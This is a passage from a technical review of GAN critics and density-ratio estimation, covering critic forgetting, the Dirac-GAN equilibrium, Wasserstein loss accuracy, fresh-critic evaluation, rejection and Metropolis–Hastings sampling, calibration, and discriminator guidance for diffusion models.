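Thanh-Tung and Tran trained a GAN on real data from eight small clusters arranged in a circle. The generator produced samples in only one small region at a time. The critic could separate these from the distant real clusters without learning where the clusters were, and it gave higher scores to points further from the generated samples, whether or not those points were real. By step 3,500, it classified the generated samples from step 3,000 as real. The generator's samples moved around the circle indefinitely,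 returning to regions they had already visited.

They found similar behaviour on images. For handwritten digits, they plotted the critic's output along a line through each real image in a fixed random direction. At step 100,000 the output fell along this line for every image they plotted, and at step 200,000 it rose. A convolutional critic trained on celebrity faces forgot less, but a critic of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 nearly showed the same reversal. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) likewise proposes that forgetting lets a generator whose samples have little variety return to kinds of sample it had abandoned.

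The critic's loss covers only the current generator's samples, so it can take the same values each time the generator goes around the circle. To detect forgetting, one has to save samples from earlier generators and score them with the current critic.

### The flat critic at equilibrium

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes the equilibrium for two sufficiently flexible networks as a perfect generator and a critic that returns 0 everywhere on the real distribution. Such a critic gives the generator no training signal, and its scores cannot rank one real image above another.

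However, the ordinary loss does not necessarily push the critic towards this flat state. Mescheder and colleagues show this with the Dirac-GAN, which has only two parameters. Every real sample is the number 0, the generator always produces the number $\theta$, and the critic's score for an input $x$ is $\psi x$. The logistic loss is then

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \log 2 + \log\big(1+e^{\psi\theta}\big).$$

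If $\theta = 0$, the generator is perfect and the loss is $\log 4$ for every value of $\psi$. The critic therefore has no gradient to reduce its slope, and unless $\psi$ is also 0, that slope pushes the generator away from $\theta = 0$. Mescheder and colleagues proved that, under the original generator loss and with infinitely small steps, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant, so the two parameters circle the equilibrium without approaching it. If both networks take finite steps at the same time, the parameters spiral outwards. With the non-saturating loss and infinitely small steps, the parameters do converge, but extremely slowly.

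On a circle of radius 1, the loss varies between 1.17 and 1.67 and equals $\log 4 \approx 1.386$ four times per lap. At two of these points, the generator is perfect and the critic is at its steepest. At the other two, the generator is farthest from the real data and the critic is flat. A loss of $\log 4$ therefore would not distinguish the best generator from the worst.

Adding noise to the critic's inputs or using an R1 or R2 penalty makes the Dirac-GAN converge. A Wasserstein critic, with or without the one-centred penalty, does not converge if it gets a fixed number of updates per generator step. Mescheder and colleagues point out that this instability arises only when the real data lie on a low-dimensional surface, as images probably do.

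Trained image critics are not flat. Thanh-Tung and Tran trained GANs on handwritten digits with three kinds of gradient penalty, and throughout training, the critic's output along a random line through a real image peaked at that image. This peak doesn't rule out equilibrium, because moving an image in a random direction turns it into noise, and the equilibrium critic only has to be flat on the data. The scores of training and generated images are better evidence of whether a GAN has reached equilibrium. At equilibrium, both would be 0, and a hinge critic would have a loss of 2. The loss of BigGAN's hinge critic approached zero, and StyleGAN2's scores for training and generated images drifted apart.

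### Whether the Wasserstein loss tracks quality

The Wasserstein distance reflects how far apart two distributions are even when they don't overlap, so a critic that estimated it well would have a more informative loss than a logistic critic. In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou claimed that their critic's loss tracks the quality of the generated images.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky et al., 2017) reports experiments on photographs of bedrooms, with five critic updates per generator update. Clipping each of the critic's weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 limited its slope. With a DCGAN generator and with a simpler fully connected one, the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance fell as the images improved. In a third run, which failed because the step size was too large, neither the estimate nor the images changed. When the critic was trained with the logistic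 loss instead, the corresponding estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed near its maximum of $\log 2$, or rose, while the DCGAN's images improved.

Arjovsky and colleagues judged sample quality by eye and did not propose the critic's distance estimate as a way to evaluate finished generators. The estimate contains an unknown scaling factor that depends on the critic's design, which makes it hard to compare GANs with different critics. They also didn't know how close the estimate was to the actual distance.

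Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, measured the accuracy. They took two sets of 512 images, computed the distance between the sets with a standard optimal-transport program, and trained critics for 500 steps to estimate it. Besides weight clipping and the gradient penalty, they tested the c-transform, which does without a limit on the critic's slope. It takes the critic's scores $s(x)$ for the real images and calculates the corresponding value for each generated image $y$ as

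$$s^c(y) = \min_x\big\{\lVert x-y\rVert - s(x)\big\},$$

where the minimum is over the real images in the batch. The estimate is the average of $s$ over the real images plus the average of $s^c$ over the generated ones. The following results are for critics trained and evaluated on all 512 images at once.

| Dataset | Actual distance | Weight clipping | Gradient penalty | c-transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
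| MNIST | 12.65 | 2.03 | 4.21 | 12.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.78 | 4.00 | 11.10 | 24.77 |
| CelebA | 43.07 | 20.93 | 28.17 | 43.06 |

The two methods common in GANs gave estimates that were far too low and depended on training details. When Mallasto and colleagues trained the gradient-penalty critic on batches of 64, its estimate for the same CIFAR-10 images fell from 11.10 to 3.59. These estimates came after only 500 training steps, and in a longer test neither method had fully converged after 15,000.

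Training a critic for longer does not necessarily make its estimate of the Wasserstein distance accurate. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained gradient-penalty critics for 300,000 updates on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. This is easier than estimating the distance during GAN training, where the generator keeps changing. The actual distance was 41.21, but after correcting for slopes above the limit, the estimates were about a tenth of that for every penalty strength, batch size, step size and network they tried.

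An estimate that was always a tenth of the Wasserstein distance could still track the generator's progress. But when Stanczuk and colleagues trained a gradient-penalty GAN on celebrity faces, the loss didn't fall while the images improved. They explain that the loss reflects how well the generator does against the current critic, which also changes. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the loss did follow image quality, but their GAN used a different network design and limited the critic's slope in a different way, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together they show that the loss follows quality in some set-ups and not in others. A Wasserstein loss that has stopped falling is therefore weak evidence that the generator has stopped improving.

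#### Accurate estimates and blurry images

Both groups also found that the more accurate loss produced worse images. Mallasto and colleagues trained GANs on celebrity faces for 50,000 generator steps. The c-transform estimated the distance between batches well but produced blurry faces that resembled averages of many photographs. The gradient penalty produced the best images.

Stanczuk and colleagues traced part of the problem to the distance itself. They measured a distance of 47.91 between batches of real faces and a batch of copies of the average face. When they replaced the average face with the centres of clusters of similar photographs, the distance was 39.44. Two batches of real faces were further apart than in either of these comparisons. This is because the distance adds up differences between pixels, and two sharp portraits can differ in many pixels, while a blurred average is moderately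 close to every photograph. A generator that minimised this batch distance would learn to produce blurred averages.

Larger batches would reduce the discrepancy, but not by enough. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, so the true distance was zero. They estimated by extrapolation that reducing the measured distance to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. They also tried the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the distance that needs far fewer samples, and still got blurry faces. This supports their view that comparing images pixel by pixel is a separate problem that more data would not solve.

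### Why training works without an accurate distance

If a better estimate of the distance leads to worse images, minimising that distance cannot fully explain why GANs work. Stanczuk and colleagues discuss several other explanations.

Fedus and colleagues argued in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) that GANs do not need to reduce a divergence at every step. Thanh-Tung and Tran report that Fedus and colleagues observed on many real datasets that neither the Kullback–Leibler nor the Jensen–Shannon divergence fell as training continued, and suggested that the generator can approach the real distribution along many unpredictable paths. On this account, the alternating updates matter more than the quantity an optimal critic would measure, and there is no reason to expect the critic's loss to fall steadily.

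Another explanation is that the generator improves mainly because the critic is limited. According to Stanczuk and colleagues, Schäfer and colleagues argue in *Implicit Competitive Regularization in GANs* (2020) that an unrestricted critic can defeat any generator by exploiting errors that people cannot see. A useful critic must therefore be unable to exploit some differences between real and generated images. When Stanczuk and colleagues tested GANs on data from eight clusters, a critic whose design guaranteed a limited slope improved both a Wasserstein GAN and an ordinary logistic GAN, although the limit has no theoretical connection to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

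A large comparison by Lucic and colleagues in 2017 also suggests that the choice of loss matters less than it seems. According to Stanczuk and colleagues' summary, it covered seven types of GAN on four datasets, with 100 random training configurations for each type. No loss was consistently best, and with suitable settings the original non-saturating GAN came close to the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty.

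These explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not establish how much each contributes. The blurry images are strong evidence against minimising a pixel-based distance between batches, but weaker evidence against divergence minimisation in general, because a distance based on learned features, which Stanczuk and colleagues propose trying, might not favour averages.

### Training a fresh critic

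A more reliable approach is to freeze the generator and train a new critic from scratch against it. The new critic's task doesn't change during training, so it doesn't lag behind the generator or forget what it has learned, and the generator hasn't adapted to the new critic's weaknesses. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2019) uses the final loss of such a critic to measure the generator. Such measures are called neural network divergences, and lower values are better.

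The new critic compares generated samples with held-out images. Gulrajani and colleagues tested whether this exposes memorisation. They compared a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with a "generator" that simply returned the training images:

| Measure | GAN | Memorised training set |
|---|---|---|
| FID, against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID, against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Fresh critic, against training images | 12.8 | 0.000169 |
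| Fresh critic, against test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

FID ranks the memorised images above the GAN's samples even when the comparison uses test images. The fresh critic reverses this ranking once it trains on test images. Its ability to memorise helps, because a generator that only returns 50,000 fixed images repeats itself, and the critic can learn to recognise those images. A GAN keeps producing new samples, so the critic has to find differences that apply to all of them.

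Gulrajani and colleagues measured how strongly each method rewards variety by finding how many training images a memoriser must store to score better than a well-trained GAN. On small ImageNet images, it needed 32 under the Inception Score, 1,024 under FID, 32,768 under a small fresh critic, and more than a million under the standard one. The standard critic could detect so much repetition because it was trained on 25 million generated samples.

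The fresh critic also gave more plausible results over a whole training run. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a GAN with 18 million weights on 50,000 images, and every 2,000 steps they trained critics from scratch against its generator. The measure fell steadily throughout the run. It was also much lower for training images than for test images, which showed that the generator had overfitted.

The method has three limitations. The new critic trains on the test images, so it can memorise them if there are too few. Gulrajani and colleagues checked this on 64 GANs and found that results with 10,000 test images were biased but correlated strongly with results from 1.29 million. The measure may also favour GANs over other generators, because GANs train against a similar critic. A GAN scored 12.97, where lower is better, while two models trained in other ways scored 16.17 and 18.11. The score also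 depends on the critic's design and training schedule, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same implementation. Gulrajani and colleagues used the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty, but they didn't need an accurate Wasserstein distance, because they defined the measure by what their chosen critic can distinguish.

#### Comparing the original critic with new ones

Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared three critics of the same generator. The original critic supplied the gradients used to train the generator, as usual. They trained an auxiliary critic alongside it with the same data and loss but different initial random weights, and passed none of its gradients to the generator. They trained an independent critic only after the generator was finished. For each critic, they calculated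 the gap between its average scores for real and generated images.

They repeated this with original critics of different sizes, from 8 to 256 channels per layer. Training with larger original critics produced better-looking images and smaller gaps for the auxiliary and independent critics. On CIFAR-10, these gaps also agreed fairly well with FID. But the original critic's gap did not track image quality. On CIFAR-10 test images it fluctuated around zero, as a random critic's would.

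The auxiliary critic is the most informative comparison because it trains on the same changing generator output as the original critic. When the two have the same design, the main difference is that the generator trains against only the original. Adlam and colleagues found that, when the original critic was small, the generator could reduce that critic's gap to zero without reducing the auxiliary critic's. The generator had learned to produce samples that the original critic scored like real data, without matching the real distribution. Developers can check for this during training by adding an auxiliary critic, though this requires training a second network.

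#### A bounded measure

Xu and colleagues derived a newer measure from the relative density ratio $r$. The objective that trains their network to estimate $r$ also yields the squared Hellinger distance between the real distribution and the even mixture $m$:

$$H^2(p,m) = 1-\int\sqrt{p(x)\,m(x)}\,dx.$$

This distance ranges from 0 for a perfect generator to $1-1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.293) for one whose samples never overlap with real ones. Its scale is fixed, unlike that of the gap between Wasserstein scores. In the example with three kinds of image, the distance is only 0.004, so it also gives little weight to the missing rare images.

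Xu and colleagues therefore also examine $r$ for individual samples. They prove that if two distributions have the same support, replacing each sample with its exact density ratio preserves every f-divergence between them. The same holds for $r$, which is a one-to-one function of the density ratio. Even when the average of $r$ is close to its ideal value, a histogram of $r$ for real and generated images can show a small group of real images with values near 2. The generator almost never produces images like these.

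## Using scores to filter and reweight generated samples

An accurate density ratio would indicate which of a generator's images are too common and which are too rare, so one could correct the generator's output without more training. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues tried this in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018), using the critic left over from GAN training. They first asked why that critic should contain anything useful that the generator hasn't already learned from it. One of their answers is that it may be harder for a network to produce a distribution than to detect another network's errors in producing it. Another is that people stop training early to save computation.

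### Rejection sampling with exact ratios

Rejection sampling draws samples from one distribution and discards some of them, so that the rest follow another distribution. With an optimal logistic critic, it works like this:

1. Generate an image $x$ and compute its density ratio from the score, $r(x) = e^{s(x)}$.
2. Divide by $M$, the largest ratio that any image can have.
3. Keep the image with probability $r(x)/M$, and otherwise discard it.

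The density of the accepted images is proportional to $q(x)\,r(x)/M = p(x)/M$, so they follow the real distribution. On average, the program accepts one image in $M$.

In the example with ordinary, blurry and rare images, $M$ is 100. A million generated images would give the following result.

| Kind | Generated | Acceptance probability | Accepted | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800,000 | 0.01125 | 9,000 | 90% |
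| Blurry | 199,900 | 0.0045 | 900 | 9% |
| Rare | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The accepted images have exactly the real proportions, at the cost of discarding 99% of the output.

Discarding every image below a threshold would be simpler, but it doesn't restore the real distribution. A threshold of 0 removes all the blurry images, although 9% of real photographs are blurry, and rare images make up only about 0.01% of what remains. A threshold of 1 leaves only rare images.

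Azadi and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same acceptance rate on points from 25 small clusters arranged in a grid. A hard threshold lost 5 of the clusters when they used a critic trained further after the GAN was finished. When they used the critic as GAN training had left it, the threshold kept points from only 4 clusters, but those points were the cleanest of all. Judging the filters only by the quality of individual samples would therefore have favored the one that lost the most clusters.

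Filtering cannot add a kind of image that the generator never produces, so Azadi and colleagues assume that the real and generated distributions have the same support. They concede that this assumption is false for large datasets.

### Rejection sampling with a trained critic

For ImageNet, Azadi and colleagues used the Self-Attention GAN (SAGAN), whose critic trains with the hinge loss. They added one more layer on top of the critic because its scores don't give a ratio, and trained this layer with the logistic loss on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 from ImageNet.

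Nobody can compute $M$, the largest ratio of data density to generator density, for real images. "Discriminator Rejection Sampling" estimates it as the highest ratio among 10,000 generated images and raises it whenever a higher one turns up later. Every acceptance probability therefore depends on one extreme score, and training constrains extreme scores least. Because the score is the logarithm of the ratio, a top score that is too high by 3 makes every other image's acceptance probability about 20 times too low.

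The acceptance probabilities were in fact tiny. Out of 20,000 generated images, 98.9% had less than one chance in 10,000 of acceptance. Azadi and colleagues therefore added a shift, $\gamma$. Leaving out a small constant for numerical stability, they replaced the acceptance probability $u = r/M$ with

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{u}{1-u}-\gamma\right),$$

and set $\gamma$ separately for each batch, at the 80th percentile of the log-odds inside the bracket. An image at that percentile then has an even chance of acceptance.

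On the clusters, the share of points within four standard deviations of a cluster centre rose from 70% to 90%, and the average number of clusters found stayed at 24.8. On ImageNet, the FID of an improved SAGAN fell from 14.79 to 13.57 (the abstract has 13.75, probably a typo), and the Inception Score rose from 62.36 to 76.08. The Inception Score is high when a classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes. It improved by 22% and the FID by only 8%, so some of the gain may come from selecting images that are easy to classify.

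With the shift, the filter is no longer guaranteed to recover the real distribution. In the three-kinds example, the 80th percentile falls among the ordinary images, so the filter accepts half of them. It also accepts 28% of the blurry images and all the rare ones.

Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, worked out the best rule for a fixed acceptance rate. It multiplies every ratio by the same constant and caps the result at 1:

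$$a(x) = \min\!\big(c\,r(x),\,1\big).$$

They proved that this rule minimises every f-divergence from the real distribution when the ratios are exact. The table compares it with the shift when both accept 46% of the images.

| Kind | Generated | After the shift | After the optimal rule | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 87.5% | 90.9% | 90% |
| Blurry | 19.99% | 12.4% | 9.1% | 9% |
| Rare | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1% |

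The optimal rule gets the balance of ordinary and blurry images right, whereas the shift leaves too many blurry ones. Both leave far too few rare images. A filter that accepts 46% of its input can make a kind of image at most 2.2 times as common, even if it keeps every image of that kind. Correcting a large shortage therefore requires discarding most of the output.

Verine and colleagues also tested the rules on the 25 clusters at an acceptance rate of about 40%. The share of good samples was 55.8% without a filter, 89.9% with the shift and 92.5% with the optimal rule.

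A filter can remove samples that the generator produces too often, but it can't add ones the generator never produces, so it works best with a generator that covers the whole data distribution. Verine and colleagues therefore trained generators to minimise the divergence that remains after filtering. With half of the images accepted, this lowered the FID on CelebA to 5.42, from 6.33 for ordinary training with the same logistic loss. On CIFAR-10 the FID fell from 11.18 to 8.98, but a filtered hinge GAN reached 8.43, so the choice of loss mattered as much on that dataset as training for the filter.

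### Metropolis–Hastings sampling

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, objected that the shift makes the filter aim at the wrong distribution even if the critic is perfect. They replaced rejection sampling with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs no estimate of $M$. The program keeps a current image $x$, generates a candidate $x'$ and moves to the candidate with probability

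$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{r(x')}{r(x)}\right).$$

After many steps, usually 640, the sampler outputs the current image. *Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018) proposed the same use of a trained critic.

In the three-kinds example, a chain at an ordinary image accepts a blurry candidate with probability 0.40 and always accepts a rare one. At a rare image, it accepts only about one candidate in a hundred, so it stays there for about 100 steps. Rare candidates appear only once in 10,000 steps, but because the chain stays at each one for so long, rare images make up the correct 1% of the chain.

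Such chains normally have to run for a while before their output stops depending on the starting point. Turner and colleagues avoid this by starting each chain at a real photograph, which already follows the target distribution. If the chain never moves, the program starts again from a generated image, so it can't output the photograph. They acknowledge that these restarts could introduce a small bias. A larger drawback is the amount of computation, since the program must generate hundreds of images to produce one finished image.

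The share of candidates accepted depends on how well the critic separates real from generated images. Turner and colleagues measured this separation by the AUC, the probability that a random real image scores higher than a random generated one. Below an AUC of 0.90, the chain accepted more than 20% of candidates, and at 0.95 it accepted 10%. Filtering therefore takes the least computation when the generator is already good.

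### Calibration

Both methods need probabilities that match observed frequencies. Turner and colleagues tested this on $N$ held-out real and generated images with the statistic

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i \big(y_i - D(x_i)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i D(x_i)\big(1-D(x_i)\big)}},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one, and $D$ is the critic's output after the sigmoid. For a calibrated critic, $Z$ behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. Suppose half of 10,000 images are real and the critic gives each one a probability of 0.6. It then predicts 6,000 real images instead of 5,000, and $Z$ is about −20.

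For a DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10, $Z$ ranged from −77.57 to 48.98 over the first 60 passes through the data. If the critic were calibrated, $Z$ should have stayed within about ±3.35 across that many tests. The critic instead switched between greatly overestimating and greatly underestimating the share of real images.

To calibrate the probabilities, Turner and colleagues held out part of the training data, such as 10%, and added an equal number of generated images. They then fitted a simple curve that converts the critic's output into the observed frequency of real images, trying logistic regression, beta regression and isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases. All three brought $Z$ close to its expected range, with calibrated values between −2.91 and 3.60. A Wasserstein critic's scores can't be used as probabilities without this step.

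Calibration improved the Inception Score of both filters on a DCGAN:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.88 | 2.33 |
| Rejection sampling, raw scores | 2.98 | 2.51 |
| Rejection sampling, calibrated | 3.07 | 2.87 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, raw scores | 3.11 | 2.68 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, calibrated | 3.38 | 3.11 |

$Z$ is a weak test because it compares only totals. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a critic that returned 0.5 for every image would have a $Z$ of 0 on an even mix of real and generated images. Turner and colleagues observed something like this on CelebA, where a period of unstable training produced trivially calibrated critics.

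Perfect calibration guarantees that the density ratio is right on average among images with the same score, but not that it is right for each image. Suppose again that the critic can't distinguish blurry images from rare ones and gives both a score of −0.69. In an even mix of real and generated images, one third of the images with this score are real, as the sigmoid of −0.69 predicts, so the critic is calibrated. But rejection sampling would discard more than half of the rare images and reduce their share of the samples from 0.01% to 0.005%, although the generator already makes too few of them. A calibration curve can't fix this because its only input is the score.

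### Sampling in the generator's input space

Rejection sampling and Metropolis–Hastings wait for the generator to produce a good image by chance. Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, instead use the critic's gradient to adjust the random numbers $z$ that go into the generator. If $p_0(z)$ is the usual distribution of these numbers, they sample from a density proportional to

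$$p_0(z)\,e^{s(G(z))}.$$

If the logistic critic is optimal and the real and generated distributions have the same support, the resulting images follow the real distribution exactly, because each image gets the weight $r(x)$, as it would in rejection sampling.

They draw from this density using Langevin dynamics. Each step moves $z$ slightly in the direction that raises $\log p_0(z) + s(G(z))$ and then adds random noise. The noise keeps the process from just climbing to the nearest peak. If the steps are small and numerous enough, the process visits inputs in proportion to the density.

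On CIFAR-10, Che and colleagues raised the Inception Score of a spectrally normalised GAN from 8.22 to 9.09 and lowered its FID from 21.7 to 15.42. Calibration contributed little, since the figures without it were 9.05 and 15.76. For the DCGAN in the table above, they report an Inception Score of 3.68 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.38 for calibrated Metropolis–Hastings.

Their method still can't produce images outside the generator's range. Adding a little noise to the output and sampling that noise as well lets the method correct images that are slightly off, but it doesn't recover a kind of image far from everything the generator makes.

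### Why better samples don't prove accurate ratios

In these experiments, scores that were clearly not accurate log ratios still improved the samples. Turner and colleagues obtained higher Inception Scores with raw critics that failed their calibration test by a wide margin. Che and colleagues raised the Inception Score of a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10 from 3.07 to 3.61, although they argue that even an optimal Wasserstein critic doesn't contain enough information to recover the real distribution. They suggest that such a critic may approximate a log ratio in practice, but the samples can improve even if it doesn't.

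Favouring high-scoring samples raises the average quality as long as badly formed images tend to score lower than well-formed ones from the same generator. The sizes of the scores don't have to be right.

The proportions do depend on the sizes of the log ratios. Suppose a critic ranks the three kinds of image correctly but doubles every log ratio. Rejection sampling then produces images in proportion to $q\,(p/q)^2 = p^2/q$, which gives 49% ordinary, 2% blurry and 49% rare. A measure of sharpness would improve, because there are fewer blurry images than among real photographs. But rare images would make up almost half the output, compared with 1% of real photographs.

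Testing the ratios themselves requires checking whether the filtered samples have the right proportions. Turner and colleagues checked this for the 25 clusters, which should all be equally common. On average, the samples' divergence from equal shares was five times smaller with Metropolis–Hastings than with rejection sampling. This is good evidence that calibrated ratios can be roughly right in two dimensions.

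The evidence for images is weaker. Turner and colleagues found that filtering made the scores of generated CIFAR-10 images resemble those of real ones, but the critic that gave the scores had also done the filtering. They also asked five people to label images from a more advanced GAN as warped or acceptable. In five of 16 comparisons, only the unfiltered image was labelled warped, and in none was only the filtered image labelled warped. This supports the critic's ordering of images but not the accuracy of its ratios. A stronger test would be to train a new critic on filtered images and held-out photographs. If the ratios were accurate, the new critic would be unable to tell the two sets apart.

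### A separate network for the ratio

Ding, Wang and Welch (2019), in *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks*, stopped relying on the GAN's critic, which may be far from optimal or may not estimate a ratio at all. They trained a small new network for each finished generator. Its input is a list of features from an image classifier, and its output $\hat r$ estimates the density ratio directly. They minimise

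$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\hat r\,\sigma(\hat r)-\log(1+e^{\hat r})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\sigma(\hat r)\big].$$

The slope of this loss at a single input is $\sigma'(\hat r)\,(q\hat r - p)$, which is zero when $\hat r = p/q$. The loss can't fall below $-\log 2-1$. Several earlier losses for the same task had no lower limit, so a flexible network could keep reducing them by giving larger and larger ratios to the photographs it had memorised.

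The true ratio averages exactly 1 over generated samples, so Ding and colleagues add a penalty when the network's average differs from 1. They choose the strength of the penalty by comparing the estimated ratios for training photographs with those for held-out ones. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which compares the whole range of ratios, not just the averages. This comparison directly checks for memorisation, which neither the Inception Score nor FID does.

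They report substantially better results than both earlier filters on CIFAR-10, MNIST and CelebA. Their argument for using features depends on the classifier's layers being reversible, but training a classifier only to name the object in a picture does little to make it preserve everything else. The network can't correct the generator's errors in any detail that the classifier discards.

Ding and colleagues also tried resampling from a fixed pool of generated images instead of rejecting any. Their sampler gives each image a weight proportional to its ratio, then draws from the pool with replacement. In the three-kinds example, a pool of 10,000 images contains one rare image on average, with about 1% of the total weight. A new sample of 10,000 would then contain that same image about 100 times. This corrects the proportions but adds no variety, so resampling needs a large pool, as Ding and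 colleagues point out.

The same weights can correct an average without any resampling. For any quantity $h$, such as the brightness of an image,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)\,h(x)],$$

provided that the generator can produce everything that occurs in reality. This is importance weighting. It depends on the sizes of the ratios more directly than filtering does, since an ordering of the images doesn't determine their weights.

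### Guiding a diffusion model

Newer work applies critics to diffusion models. At each step from noise to image, such a model uses an estimate of the slope of the log density of noisy images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*, correct this estimate with a critic. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the densities of real and generated images at noise level $t$, then

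$$\nabla\log p_t(x) = \nabla\log q_t(x) + \nabla\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}.$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second term is the slope of an optimal logistic critic's score, so the method trains a critic on real and generated images at all noise levels and adds the slope of its score at each step.

The density-ratio argument fits this setting better than GAN training because the generator is already trained, so the critic has a fixed target and can train for as long as necessary. The noise also makes the two distributions overlap. On CIFAR-10, generating the training samples took about an hour and training the critic took ten minutes, compared with 480 hours for the diffusion model.

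Kim and colleagues lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 2.03 to 1.77. On ImageNet, it fell from 2.27 to 1.83, close to the 1.68 of real validation images. Recall, a measure of variety, rose from 0.57 to 0.64, while precision, a measure of the quality of single images, fell from 0.83 to 0.78. Both moved towards the values for real images, 0.66 and 0.75, so the improvement didn't come from keeping only the most typical images.

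One can also multiply the critic's slope by a weight $w$. An optimal critic then steers samples towards $p_t^{\,w}\,q_t^{\,1-w}$ instead of $p_t$. A weight of 2 gives $p_t^2/q_t$, the same overcorrection as doubling every log ratio in rejection sampling.

*Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic with an arbitrarily low loss can make the guided distribution arbitrarily bad. The logistic loss depends on how accurate the critic's scores are, but guidance uses their slope. Suppose the score along some direction $x$ is the correct log ratio plus a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$. The score is never wrong by more than 0.01, which hardly affects the loss, but its slope can be wrong by 10. Overfitting makes large slope errors more likely, because it makes the score change abruptly between neighbouring samples.

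They therefore added a term to the loss that fits the slope directly. In their own tests, the gains from guidance were small:

| Dataset | No guidance | Standard critic | Critic with slope term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| FFHQ | 2.54 | 2.42 | 2.41 |
| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 2.57 | 2.47 | 2.44 |

These FIDs support the slope term only weakly, since it improved on the standard critic by at most 0.03. It also made training about four times slower. The improvement from the standard critic on CIFAR-10 was much smaller than the one Kim and colleagues reported.

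A filter uses the critic's score itself, which the logistic loss trains. In 2024, Verine and colleagues applied the optimal acceptance rule to a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, using a critic that Kim and colleagues had trained. The FID fell from 1.97 to 1.58 with half the images accepted, and to 1.57 with a quarter. Neither group gained as much from guidance on that dataset. This fits the argument that critics estimate ratios better than slopes, although filtering at least doubles the computation needed for each accepted image.

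### Using a generative model as its own critic

*Direct Discriminative Optimization* builds the correction into the generative model, so that producing an image costs no more than before. The method needs a model that can compute or approximate the probability it assigns to an image, as diffusion models and autoregressive models can. (Autoregressive models produce an image piece by piece.) One copy of the trained model stays frozen as the reference, with density $p_{\text{ref}}$. A second copy, with density $p_\theta$, continues training. Together they define a critic with the score

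$$s_\theta(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

At the start, the copies are identical and every score is 0. Training then minimises the logistic critic loss on real images and images from the reference model. The optimal score is $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$, so at the optimum $p_\theta$ equals the real density $p$, and the model trained as a critic is also the improved generator. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same objective for models that generate text.

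FID fell sharply, from 1.85 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 images of a requested class and from 1.60 to 0.97 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Continuing the model's original training instead did not improve FID on CIFAR-10, so the gain there comes from the comparison with generated images, not from extra training.

In practice, however, the method doesn't aim at the real distribution. Log-likelihoods of images can be in the thousands, where the sigmoid is flat and the gradient vanishes. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* therefore multiplies the score by a small number $\beta$, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and adjusts the relative weight of the generated images. With a suitable weight, the optimum becomes

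$$p_\theta \propto p_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A $\beta$ of 0.5 would already give the distribution with 49% rare images, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the ratio to the tenth power. Training therefore has to stop well before this optimum. After each round, the researchers pick the best model across all settings and training steps and use it as the next reference. Their main measure of quality was FID, which is not very informative at values this low. The results are strong evidence that comparing real and generated images moves the model in a useful direction, but they don't show that the final likelihood ratios are accurate.

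## Scores for inputs from other generators and other datasets

When a critic is used to filter samples, it scores only images from the generator it was trained against, but detecting fakes or abnormal data means running it on inputs from other sources. Many of these inputs lie outside the supports of $p$ and $q$, where the loss doesn't constrain the score.

Suppose that inputs are single numbers, every real sample is 1 and every generated sample is 0. Two possible critics are

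$$s_A(x)=10x-5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_B(x)=5-10(x-1)^2.$$

Both give real samples 5 and generated samples −5, so their losses are identical and would stay identical with more data from the same two sources. But for an input of 3, the first returns 25 and the second −35. Which one a trained network resembles depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and how training proceeds, because every update on familiar samples also changes the scores of unfamiliar ones. Thanh-Tung and Tran's critic for eight clusters behaved like $s_A$, in that its scores rose with distance from the generated samples.

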